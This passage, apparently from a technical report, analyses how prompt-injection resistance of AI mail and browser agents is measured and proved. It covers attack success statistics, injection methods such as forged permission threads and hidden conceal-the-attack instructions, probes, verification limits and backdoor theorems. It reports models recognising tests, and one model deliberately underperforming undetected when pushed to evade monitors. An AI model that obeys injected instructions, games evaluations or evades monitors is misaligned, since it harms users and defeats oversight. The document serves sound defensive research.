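| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 1,130 fixed attacks | Off | 0.2% at one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan benchmark | 1,810 fixed attacks | On | 8.5% within 15 |
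| Opus 5, browser | Professional testers, 10 attempts per scenario | Off | 11 of 129 scenarios |
| Opus 5, browser | Professional testers, 10 attempts per scenario | On ("auto mode") | 0 of 129 scenarios |
| Beam, two sets of agent tasks | One fixed message | Off | 3.1% and 3.6% of episodes |
| Beam, two sets of agent tasks | One fixed message | A warning in the prompt | 0.3% and 0.0% of episodes |

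For Gemini 4 Argon, the nearest equivalent is the swarm study by Kurakin and colleagues, in which attackers broke 34 of 100 scenarios within 320 attempts. Google's safeguards were off and the attack goals were harmless.

The 2.0% for Opus 5 and the 8.5% for Astra can't be compared directly because the two companies' versions of the Gray Swan test differ in difficulty. Attackers succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, within 15 attempts in 20.0% of cases on Anthropic's set of attacks and in 27.0% on OpenAI's, which includes attacks from a later round. Opus 5's rate is a tenth of Sol's on Anthropic's set, and Astra's is about a third of Sol's on OpenAI's, which suggests that Opus 5 resists this kind of attack better. But this is a rough inference, and it provides little evidence about attacks written specifically for either model.

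Attack success rates are safer to compare when they are measured on the same set of attacks. On Anthropic's set, the success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) sees such results as progress in blocking specific cases but maintains that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general.

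OpenAI's own test produced a more favourable figure, with Astra resisting 99.79% of indirect injections. But OpenAI generated the attacks with its GPT-Red program and also used that approach to train Astra, so the model had probably been trained against similar attacks.

### Choosing the denominator

An operator can truthfully report very different attack success rates from the same runs. Suppose an attacker makes ten attempts, each in its own email, against each of ten mail tasks. The assistant opens only 40 of the 100 emails and obeys the injections in two of them, in different tasks. The attack success rate is then 2% of attempts, 5% of the injections the assistant read, or 20% of tasks.

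Anthropic's *Prompt injection defenses* counts only the attacks that the model encountered. By that measure, 1.4% of attacks on Opus 4.5's browser agent succeeded with improved safeguards. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes building an injection and then trying it on many different conversation histories, because the attacker doesn't know what the user has been discussing. The resulting rate measures how widely one injection works, so it could be low even if the injection worked every time on one particular user.

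Safeguards affect a reported rate at least as much as the denominator does, as two headlines about Anthropic's browser tests show. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* is about Opus 4.8, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* refers to the 0 of 129. That zero holds only in auto mode, which combines a check on incoming tool results with a classifier that can block outgoing tool calls. With auto mode off, 3.70% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. Opus 4.8 had already stopped all but one of 1,290 attempts with auto mode on. The zero is therefore evidence about a product with both layers running. If the mail assistant calls the same model without them, the relevant row is the one with 11 broken scenarios.

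### One attempt and many

A rate for single attempts says little about an attacker who can keep trying. If every attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success within *k* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The next table compares this formula with reported results. The Opus 4.5 row comes from an older Gray Swan test, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

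| Model and test | One attempt | *k* | Within *k*, if independent | Within *k*, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan (Anthropic's set) | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67.5% | 32.5% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66.1% | 7.1% |

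The reported figures are all lower than the formula predicts, mainly because scenarios differ in difficulty. An attacker who succeeds half the time in one scenario and never in another has an average success rate of 25%, but more attempts will never succeed in the second. Attempts within a scenario may also fail together, for example if an attacking program keeps trying variations of one bad idea.

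The lower figures also mean that the average hides weak scenarios. The last two rows have almost the same rate per attempt, yet the attacker broke 13 of 40 coding scenarios and only 1 of 14 computer-use scenarios. The computer-use rate of 0.54% comes from 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in the same scenario. The attacker's success rate was therefore 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13. An attacker targeting a user doing that task would need about 13 attempts on average, while the overall rate suggests about 185. The auditor should ask for results per scenario and check whether the weak ones resemble answering mail.

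The number of scenarios also matters. Every percentage for Opus 4.6 within 200 attempts is a multiple of one fourteenth, so the 78.6% presumably means 11 of 14 scenarios. If those 14 were a random sample of computer-use tasks, a 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 49% to 95%.

Safeguards can reduce the success rate per attempt without protecting more scenarios. The lower rate slows an attacker down, but one who keeps trying may still get through. On computer use, probes (safeguards that inspect tool results before the model acts on them) cut the share of successful attempts against Opus 4.8 from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the attacker broke eight scenarios with the probes on and seven with them off. The extra scenario is probably due to chance. On coding tasks, the probes lowered both measures, cutting the share of successful attempts from 7.03% to 2.09% and the number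 of broken scenarios from 23 to 15 of 40.

Reflection reports a similar contrast for Beam. Gray Swan tested it with an adaptive attacker that had up to 200 attempts in each of 85 scenarios. Individual injections rarely worked, but the attacker could find a working one in most scenarios.

### What zero successes can support

If the true success rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all fail to produce a success is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only one time in twenty:

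(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

For the browser result, 0 of 129, the bound is 2.3%, which is compatible with an attacker succeeding in about one scenario in 43.

Ten attempts at one scenario are not ten independent trials, as Opus 5's single weak computer-use scenario showed, so counting all 1,290 attempts would give a bound that is too low, at 0.23%. Small differences between products also mean little at this sample size. With auto mode on, the attacker broke one scenario for Opus 4.8 and none for Opus 5. Even if both had the same true rate of 1 in 129, a test would end with no broken scenarios 37% of the time.

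Supporting a claim that the attack success rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials with no successful attacks, and supporting a claim of below one in a million takes about three million. If one attack succeeds, the one-in-a-million claim needs about 4.7 million trials in total. Running three million trials in parallel may be affordable, but finding three million independent scenarios is much harder, and repeating a few hundred scenarios many times does not provide the same evidence.

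Whether an operator needs such a low rate depends on how many injections the assistant will meet. If it reads *N* documents, a share *q* of them contain injections, and each injection succeeds with probability *r*, then the expected number of hijacks is *N* × *q* × *r*. Take a million documents and the 0.2% that Opus 5 scored for a single attempt:

- If the documents are random web pages, and about one in 100,000 contains an injection, as Khodayari and colleagues found, the assistant meets ten injections. The expected number of hijacks is 0.02.
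- If every document is an attacker's email, the expected number is 2,000.
- If every document is hostile and the true rate is at the 2.3% bound from the browser test, it is 23,000.

The average success rate can mislead when an attacker sends many copies of the same document. If a million customers of the same assistant receive the same email, the attack will tend to succeed on most of them or fail on most of them. One wording in 500 might work nearly every time, while the others almost always fail. The average across many campaigns would still be about 2,000 hijacks per million emails, but a single campaign could hijack the assistants of almost nobody or almost everybody.

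### Attackers choose their cases

The bound of 3/*n* assumes that future attacks come from the same source as the test cases. This is reasonable for machine parts that wear out, but less so for an attacker, who looks for the agent's weakest point. If one email in 10,000 worked every time, a test of 129 random emails would have a 98.7% chance of missing every such email. An attacker who found one could keep using it until somebody noticed.

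Reflection's researchers put the same fixed message into tool results in 1,509 episodes and ran them on many models. In the message, the attacker posed as the user and asked the agent to complete another task first. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with no defence prompt, never complied. If the episodes are treated as independent trials, that gives an upper bound of 0.2% on this attack's success rate. Yet in the study by Kurakin and colleagues, the strongest swarm broke the same model in 99 of 100 scenarios within 150 attempts. The tools and goals were different, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but a gap this large is hard to explain without the difference in attackers. Reflection warns that a rate of 0.00% does not mean the model would never fail against other attacks.

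Anthropic ran into the same difficulty with Opus 4.6. An earlier version of its computer-use attacker never succeeded against the model with extended thinking on, even within 200 attempts. The 78.6% came from a stronger version that Anthropic commissioned because the old test could no longer measure progress.

Real attacks may succeed less often than published rates suggest, because adaptive tests give the attacker advantages that real attackers rarely have. A developer can fairly raise this objection, but it depends on how attackers behave, so more clean trials would not strengthen it.

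### Changes after the test

An attack success rate also applies only to the configuration tested. Reflection's warning, a short paragraph telling the agent to treat tool output as data, reduced the rate for Inkling 1T, another open-weight model, from 43.4% to 1.1% on the larger set of tasks. An operator who writes a new system prompt without such a paragraph can't rely on the lower figure.

Other settings, such as extended thinking, have less predictable effects. On coding tasks without safeguards, 7.03% of attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded with extended thinking and 17.44% without it. In the browser, the rates were 31.5% with thinking and 17.8% without it. An operator who turned thinking off to save money could therefore make a browser agent safer but a coding agent more vulnerable.

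Developers also change safeguards for reasons other than security. In Anthropic's browser test of Opus 4.6, attackers broke 1 of 389 scenarios with the old safeguards and 3 with the updated ones. The difference could easily be chance, and the update was probably worthwhile because it made false alarms 15 times rarer in ordinary traffic. But the old attack success rate no longer described the product, and retesting a claimed rate of one in a million would take another three million trials.

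### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently after release, even with the same configuration, because it may notice when it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. Newer models may well do better.

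Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned explicitly about whether it was in training or testing, and that this moderately affected its behaviour, mainly its willingness to cooperate with misuse or harmful instructions. Opus 5 voiced such suspicions less often than Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5, but Anthropic could not say why. Analysis of the model's internal states also found cases where it took a grader into account without mentioning it, so counting written suspicions will underestimate how often a model suspects a test.

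The written reasoning may also become less useful as evidence. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers pushed Astra to evade their monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. In September 2026, OpenAI added a note to the system card saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

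These measurements concern misuse and misaligned behaviour, so the size and direction of any effect on prompt injection are uncertain. An assistant that suspects a test may look harder for hidden instructions and resist more than it would in ordinary work. It could also forward a mailbox's contents because it decides the mailbox is fake and nobody would be harmed, which would make the test too pessimistic. Either could happen without the model intending to deceive anyone.

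The auditor can make it harder for the agent to recognise a test by planting injections in copies of real mailboxes, with the users' consent, because an inbox with four emails and no history looks artificial. OpenAI did something comparable when it simulated Astra's deployment on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The simulation measured misaligned behaviour in general, but the method would suit injection too. The agent may still recognise the test if the injection itself looks like part of one.

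### The older argument from safety-critical software

Engineers faced the problem of proving very low failure rates long before language models. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered requirements such as at most one failure in a billion hours of operation for flight-control software. A billion hours is about 114,000 years. A thousand copies running at once would still need 114 years to accumulate that many hours, and showing with confidence that the software meets the requirement would take a multiple of that.

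Butler and Finelli objected to the obvious solution of combining several less reliable components. If two separately written programs each fail one time in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both fail only one time in a million. But they argued that separately written programs do not reliably fail independently, since programmers find the same inputs difficult, and that testing for independence takes about as many trials as testing the combined system directly.

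Their objection applies to the layered safeguards around current agents. Anthropic describes the two layers of auto mode as failing independently, because one inspects incoming data and the other outgoing actions. Suppose each layer misses 5% of attacks. If the misses are independent, 0.25% of attacks get past both. But a forged message that makes the incoming email look like the user's might also make the outgoing call look authorised, and in the worst case the combined rate is still 5%. To support the 0.25% figure, an auditor needs about 1,200 trials of the whole system with no successful attack, however much they know about each layer separately. The browser test's 129 scenarios are too few.

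Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. If an observer has no prior reason to expect a particular failure rate, then a period of operation without failure gives only about an even chance of getting through another period of the same length. The equivalent for separate trials is that, after *n* clean trials, the probability that the next *m* are also clean is

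(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

This formula treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible before the test. After 129 clean browser scenarios, it gives a 50% chance that the next 129 will be clean and an 11.5% chance that the next 1,000 will be. Because auto mode was designed to stop attacks, the operator could fairly start from a more favourable assumption. The conclusion would then depend on the evidence for that assumption, which must come from outside the 129 trials.

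Testing is still useful, because a mail assistant doesn't need to be as reliable as flight-control software. If the user approves every outgoing email and each hijack would cause only minor trouble, an attack success rate of one in a thousand might be good enough, and an auditor can test for that.

### Forecasting failures from smaller samples

Counting only successes discards information, because an email that almost hijacked the assistant counts the same as one that had no effect. Jones and colleagues (2025) use these near misses in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by estimating, for each query in a test, the probability that the model would produce the unwanted behaviour. When the behaviour is a specific piece of text, they can calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each token, without waiting for the text to appear.

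They then look at the largest probabilities in the sample. For a query with probability *p*, they calculate the score

ψ = −log(−log *p*)

which rises as *p* rises. In their data, the highest score in a sample increased roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. A developer can fit that line to a small test and extend it to the scale of deployment.

Suppose the most dangerous of 100 test emails has a one-in-a-million chance of making the assistant forward the confidential mail, and the most dangerous of 10,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The score rises by the same amount with each hundredfold increase in emails, so the line predicts that the most dangerous of a million emails would succeed about 0.2% of the time, and the most dangerous of 100 million about 1.7%. The auditor would get these predictions from 10,000 emails, none of which had caused a hijack.

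Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict the emergence of several kinds of behaviour, including power-seeking actions and help with dangerous chemistry, for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. This improves on the zero-failure bound, from which the auditor with 10,000 clean trials could conclude only that the average rate is probably below 0.03%.

The forecast assumes, however, that later queries come from the same distribution as the test and that the straight line continues. Ordinary users' queries may satisfy the first assumption fairly well. Those of an attacker who revises each email after seeing the last result do not, because every revision changes the distribution. The auditor could still use the method to predict how a particular attacking program would do if it wrote many more emails without learning from them. The method would not predict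 the success of a new kind of attack that no email in the sample used, such as forging the user's permission in a quoted thread.

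## What can be learned or proved about the model itself

An auditor can't test every email an attacker might write. Access to the mail assistant's model provides other kinds of evidence. The assistant can report what it noticed, its written reasoning may show why it acted as it did, and its internal states may show signs of an injection that it never mentions. A mathematical proof could in principle cover every possible email.

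### What an honest model can report

Suppose the auditor asks the assistant after each run whether it read anything meant to steer it, and the assistant answers honestly. It can report the white text in the vendor's mail if it recognised the text as an injection. But if it believed a forged thread, it will honestly say that the user gave permission. The reports therefore leave out the attacks that deceived the model. They help the auditor collect examples of attempted injections, but a run without a report could be an ordinary run or a successful attack.

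An injection can also include instructions to hide the attack from the user. In most scenarios of Gray Swan's public competition, Dziemian and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent's final answer gave no sign of it. In one scenario, the attacker had to write a fake marketing email that made the assistant mark an urgent deadline email as read and leave it out of the summary. Every model failed in some scenarios, although most ran with reasoning turned off.

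Even without such an instruction, a model may be unable to explain correctly why it did something. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that put an out-of-place word into Claude models' replies. The models typically described the word, correctly, as unintentional. The experimenters then planted a representation of the word in the models' activations, the numbers they compute as they read, before the word appeared. The models now sometimes accepted the word as their own and made up a reason for it. An agent influenced by a hidden line might likewise give a sincere but wrong explanation.

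### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Researchers plant hints to test whether this reasoning mentions what influenced the model. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. When the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. Like an injection, a hint is text that changes what the model does.

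*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was 53.9% for hints that played on a model's tendency to agree with a suggested answer, which are probably the kind closest to a persuasive email.

It matters which text the operator stores. In a keyword search, Young found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of their visible answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which uses the same questions and models, reports that the two texts diverged in 55.4% of 10,506 cases. The rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

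*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) gives an example of a model's private reasoning differing from its visible answer. Researchers planted a hateful motive in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, which then left Einstein off a list. When they asked about the list, the private reasoning included a statement that the model couldn't reveal the bias, but the visible answer was that the list focused on the 20th century.

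These rates depend on how researchers measure them. Young notes that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results spanning 12.9 percentage points. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also points out that a model may mention a hint while checking its answer even though the hint played no part in the reasoning. An auditor should therefore not treat a missing acknowledgement as proof that the model concealed the hint's influence, or an acknowledgement as proof that the hint caused the answer.

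A reasoning trace can faithfully report why a model acted and still repeat an attacker's lie. The model that fell for Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's forged thread cited the user's permission, which was probably its real reason for sending the email. An auditor can use the trace to identify what the model believed, but has to compare the claimed permission with the user's actual messages to find that it was false.

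Evidence from a model's written reasoning may become scarcer. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can complete many more tasks than earlier models without writing out any reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, but concludes that auditors need techniques that do not rely on reading that reasoning.

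### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. To train one for prompt injection, researchers run an agent on many tasks, some with injections, and record the activations just before each of the agent's turns. They label a turn 1 if the latest tool result contained an injection and 0 otherwise. If **h** is the list of activations at one layer, a linear probe computes

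*z* = **w** · **h** + *b*, and *p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

where *p* is the estimated probability that the agent has just read an injection. Training adjusts the weights **w** and the constant *b* until *p* matches the labels as closely as possible. The agent's own model stays the same. The probe is cheap to run because the model computes **h** anyway, but the auditor or operator needs access to the model's internals.

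In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect injections from the hidden states of eight open models with between 2 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters. They trained the probes on eight combinations of application, attack and system prompt from AgentDojo, and tested them on 16 combinations in which all three were new. The probes' AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen turn with an injection gets a higher score than one without, was 0.934–0.979, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These figures are slightly too high because the researchers used the test results to choose the best layer for each model.

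More seriously, a probe can score well without detecting injections. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, repeated the training procedure on six models. They also built a classifier that used none of the model's activations, only seven numbers such as the step in the conversation and the length of the latest tool output. It scored 0.91–0.96 in applications it had not been trained on. AgentDojo's injections arrive at predictable points and usually lengthen the tool output, so a classifier can predict them from position and length.

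Dong and colleagues had considered such shortcuts. As they added training data, the gap between training and test scores shrank, which they took as a sign that the probe relied less on shortcuts. But this check can't detect a shortcut that works in both the training and test data, as position does here.

### False alarms and unfamiliar attacks

Kale and Vishwanath tested the probes on harmless cases that matched the attacks in other ways. They also trained their own probe with such cases added to the data. The table gives the median percentage of cases that each probe flagged, with the standard probe first and theirs second.

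| What the agent had just read | Familiar applications | New applications |
|---|---|---|
| The same content at the same step, without the injection | 80 → 17 | 70 → 6 |
| A harmless notice formatted like the injection | 98 → 11 | 94 → 10 |
| A harmless instruction to a human reader | 90 → 33 | 82 → 15 |
| The injected request without its formatting | 98 → 96 | 95 → 58 |

The standard probe flagged most of the harmless cases. The new probe raised far fewer false alarms, but in new applications it missed 42% of the requests that had no special formatting. With a threshold that flagged 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, the new probe caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent in familiar applications and 82% in new ones, compared with 79% and 80% for the standard probe. Most of the improvement in familiar applications came from a better way of fitting the classifier,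 not from the added cases.

A threshold with 1% false alarms is strict enough for a first filter that passes suspicious texts to a slower check, but too loose to establish that a particular text was an attack. Suppose that one document in 100,000 contains an injection, about the rate Khodayari and colleagues found on the public web. Among a million documents, the probe would flag at most ten real injections and about 10,000 harmless texts. A second filter that takes one second per text could check all of these in under three hours, but an auditor searching old logs would have about a thousand false alarms for each real injection.

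Dong and colleagues also tried an attack that rewrote injections until they fooled the agent. The probes still scored 0.999 on Qwen3-8B and 0.992 on Gemma-4-31B, but because the attack targeted only the agent, these scores don't show how well the probes would work against an attacker trying to evade them. Kale and Vishwanath cite work by Bailey and colleagues in which attackers who knew about a probe optimised their text until the activations looked harmless, but they don't test such attacks themselves. The closest test by Dong and colleagues used a much weaker method, adding a sentence that asked the model not to represent its awareness of an injection.

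Also, this kind of probe detects only that the agent has read an injection, which the agent may still follow. Dong and colleagues call this a knowledge–action gap. They used the probe to trigger a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning. On difficult test cases, this cut attack success from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B, while the larger model's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell only from 92.4% to 89.7%. The probe's signal can therefore make an agent more resistant, but unless the signal is used to change what the agent does, a high score on the probe doesn't show whether the agent resists.

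The mail assistant's hardest cases would be difficult for a probe too. Kale and Vishwanath define an injection as text that asks the agent for something its user did not request. An email that falsely says an important client has been waiting since Monday makes no request, so a probe trained on this definition may not flag it. The organiser's checklist is harder still, because if an attacker's version reads the same as an honest one, the activations are also the same and no probe can tell the two apart.

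### The claim to be proved

A proof would have to cover every text the attacker could insert. Let *x* stand for everything the attacker does not control, including the system prompt, the user's request and the other emails. Let *s* be the attacker's text, and *A*(*x* ⊕ *s*) the set of tool calls the assistant then makes. The claim is that

for every *x* that can arise and every *s* of at most *n* tokens, *A*(*x* ⊕ *s*) contains no call in *H*,

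where *H* is the set of harmful calls. If the model chooses its words partly at random, almost any call has some tiny probability, so a realistic claim would be that the probability of a call in *H* stays below a limit ε for every *s*.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^1,000 = 10^5,000 possible texts of exactly 1,000 tokens, about the length of a long email. A machine that had tested a billion billion of them every second since the beginning of the universe would have covered fewer than 10^36.

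In principle, a proof about the assistant could cover every text without testing each one, just as anyone can prove that *x*² is never negative without trying every number. The proof would need some general fact about how the model computes its output, but the model is an enormous formula whose numbers came from training, with no simple structure for a proof to use.

### How far neural-network verification reaches

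A program that verifies a neural network starts with a region of possible inputs and calculates limits on what each part of the network can output. For example, if a unit computes max(0, *a* − *b*), and *a* and *b* both lie between 0 and 1, its output must also lie between 0 and 1. The program uses these limits to calculate the limits for the next layer, and continues to the last layer. If the final limits exclude the forbidden outputs, the program has proved that no input in the region can produce them.

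The simple method's limits become too wide. If two units always produce the same value between 0 and 1, their difference is always zero, but the method only establishes that it lies between −1 and 1. Better programs keep track of how units depend on each other and split the problem into cases, such as whether *a* − *b* is positive or not. With *k* such units, there can be up to 2^*k* cases, so even a network with 300 units could require about 10^90, although good programs can usually rule out most of them together.

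A yearly competition gives an idea of what these programs can attempt. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe its benchmarks, which include:

- ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units and five inputs each. Verification originally took from seconds to days, and some cases never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per case.
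- Two small vision transformers, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Transformers are also the usual design for language models. The programs had to show that changing each pixel by at most 1/255 could not change the network's answer.
- VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and the largest network in the competition. Some of its 18 cases allowed changes to a single pixel, others to all 150,528 input values.

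The organisers set these problems, and the programs did not necessarily solve all of them. Kimi K3, the largest model in the probe experiments, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 20,000 times as many as VGGNet-16. Progress could speed up, since Claude Code, running mostly on Opus 4.8, wrote the competition's second-placed program with two researchers in two months. Ladner and colleagues still call neural-network verification an open problem.

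Size is one obstacle, and the variety of possible attacks is another. The image properties concern small changes to a known picture, but an attacker can write a completely new email. The competition's closest case to language, safeNLP, avoids this difficulty by not verifying the language model. A separate model turns a sentence and several paraphrases into lists of 30 numbers. The verifier then draws a box around those lists and checks that a classifier with about 4,000 parameters gives the same answer everywhere inside it. The proof doesn't establish that a new paraphrase would fall inside the box.

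For the mail assistant, the verifier would also have to cover a whole run, in which each call changes what the model reads next, and the auditor would have to write *H* as a formula. Even then, the result might not apply exactly to the running system, because many verifiers are designed for exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues had to revise the competition's rules because rounding could change the answer in borderline cases.

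### A guarantee against added tokens

Certified defences achieve proofs by restricting what the attacker can do. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) proposes erase-and-check, a procedure for harmful requests that an attacker disguises by adding tokens. It relies on a safety filter, a separate classifier that labels a text safe or harmful. In the simplest case, the attacker may add up to *d* tokens at the end, and the procedure works as follows:

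1. run the filter on the whole text;
2. erase the last token and run the filter again;
3. repeat until *d* tokens are gone; and
4. reject the text if the filter flagged any version.

Suppose the filter flags a certain 12-token request, and an attacker adds three meaningless tokens to the end that make the filter classify the new text as safe. With *d* = 5, the procedure checks versions of 15, 14, 13, 12, 11 and 10 tokens. The 12-token version is the original request, so the filter flags it and the procedure rejects the text. The same happens when an attacker adds any ending of up to five tokens to a flagged request, because one of the versions is always the original. This holds however the attacker chose the tokens and whether or not they knew about the defence.

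The procedure needs only *d* + 1 checks if the attacker can only add tokens at the end of the text. If the attacker can scatter tokens anywhere, the procedure has to check every version of the text with up to *d* tokens removed. For a 100-token text and *d* = 3, that is 166,751 checks. More checks also mean more false alarms. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of texts could reject up to 21% of harmless ones if it checked 21 versions of each. The paper also offers faster variants without the guarantee. One checks a random 30% of the versions and detected more than 90% of harmful prompts disguised by GCG, the gradient attack, in about 0.03 seconds.

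The guarantee depends on the filter already detecting the undisguised request. A routine-looking instruction, such as one to send a contract to an outside address, gives the filter nothing to flag. The attacker can also write a different request instead of adding tokens to one the filter detects. For the mail assistant, erase-and-check could therefore guarantee that certain disguises will fail, but not that the assistant is safe from every email of a given length.

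### A guarantee by outvoting bad documents

A different restriction is that the attacker controls only a few of the documents the model reads. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) uses this restriction in RobustRAG, a defence for systems that look up passages to answer a question. RobustRAG divides the passages into groups and has the model answer from each group alone, so a corrupted passage can influence only its own group's answer. It then combines the answers.

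A simple vote shows where the guarantee comes from. Suppose the user asks where Thursday's meeting is, and the assistant finds ten relevant emails and answers from each one separately. Let *a* be the number of votes for the correct room and *b* the number for the most popular wrong one, before any attack. An attacker who controls *k* of the ten emails can at worst take *k* votes from the correct answer and give them to the wrong one. The correct answer still wins if

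*a* − *k* > *b* + *k*, or *a* − *b* > 2*k*.

With eight votes against one, the answer is safe from up to three corrupted emails, whatever the attacker writes in them. RobustRAG itself needs more complex ways to combine answers, because models can express the same answer in different words.

This example requires ten model calls instead of one, plus the work of combining the answers. The system also does worse on questions that require facts from several groups, such as when one email gives the day and another the room.

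The task "Answer today's meeting requests" does not meet the restriction, because each request comes in a single email. If the attacker wrote that email, no other email can outvote it. The default tests in *PRA-RAG* (2026), which presents a similar later method, use eight passages and corrupt at most 20% of them, which comes to one passage. An attacker who wrote one of the assistant's four emails would control 25%. The guarantee also covers only the final answer. If the copies of the model could make tool calls, a single corrupted copy could forward the confidential mail before the vote.

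### Wolf's theorem on rare behaviour

Some theorems seem to show that a general proof of safety is impossible. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, 2023) proves, within its framework, that if a model has any non-zero probability of showing a behaviour, there are prompts that trigger it, and that its probability increases with the length of the prompt. Training that makes a behaviour rarer without removing it therefore doesn't make the model safe.

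A simplified version of the reasoning has three premises:

1. The model acts like a mixture of a good character and a bad one, and the bad one has a small but non-zero weight α.
2. Some sentences are more typical of the bad character than of the good one.
3. The model treats each such sentence as evidence about which character it is playing, and the attacker can add as many as needed.

If each sentence is *r* times as likely to come from the bad character, then after *n* sentences the odds in favour of the bad character are

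α / (1 − α) × *r*^*n*.

If α is one in a million and *r* is 2, the odds are about even after 20 sentences and about a thousand to one after 30. If further training reduced α to one in a billion, the attacker would need only ten more sentences to reach the same odds.

This is a good reason not to infer safety from a behaviour's rarity in ordinary use. But the theorem does not show that anyone can hijack the mail assistant. A trained model may not behave like such a mixture. It could, for example, become more resistant as manipulative text accumulates, which would make premise 3 false. The prompt that the theorem guarantees may also exceed the model's context window. In the simplified version, the system prompt and the user's request count as evidence for the good character, and the attacker's text has to outweigh them. The auditor still has to examine the particular model to find out whether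 an email of realistic length can do this.

### Undecidable meanings

Glukhov and colleagues, in *LLM Censorship* (2023), address filters that judge whether a model's output is permissible. They call a filter semantic if it judges what the output means, and argue that the task can be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. One way to reach this conclusion runs:

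1. A model can output any computer program.
2. A semantic filter has to decide what a program would do when someone runs it.
3. By Rice's theorem, a standard result in computer science, no algorithm can decide every such question correctly for all programs.

Therefore no semantic filter is always right. For example, if the assistant could attach spreadsheet macros (small programs) to its replies, no filter could correctly decide for every possible macro whether it would ever send data to a stranger.

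Glukhov and colleagues also argue that a model's ability to follow instructions makes semantic filtering impossible, because someone can tell the model to disguise its output. They describe "Mosaic Prompting", in which an attacker assembles a forbidden result from permissible pieces, such as by asking about single calendar slots until they have the whole calendar.

Undecidability rules out a filter that classifies every output correctly, but a filter can err on the side of caution, for example by rejecting all macros, including harmless ones. Many useful questions are also easy to decide, such as whether a recipient's address is on a list. Most importantly, the argument is about recognising harmful outputs, not about whether an attacker can get the model to produce them, so a model could resist every injection even though no filter could verify all of its possible outputs.

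### Undetectable backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden feature that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a secret signal. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can add one that nobody else can detect. The results are about classifiers and rely on standard cryptographic assumptions.

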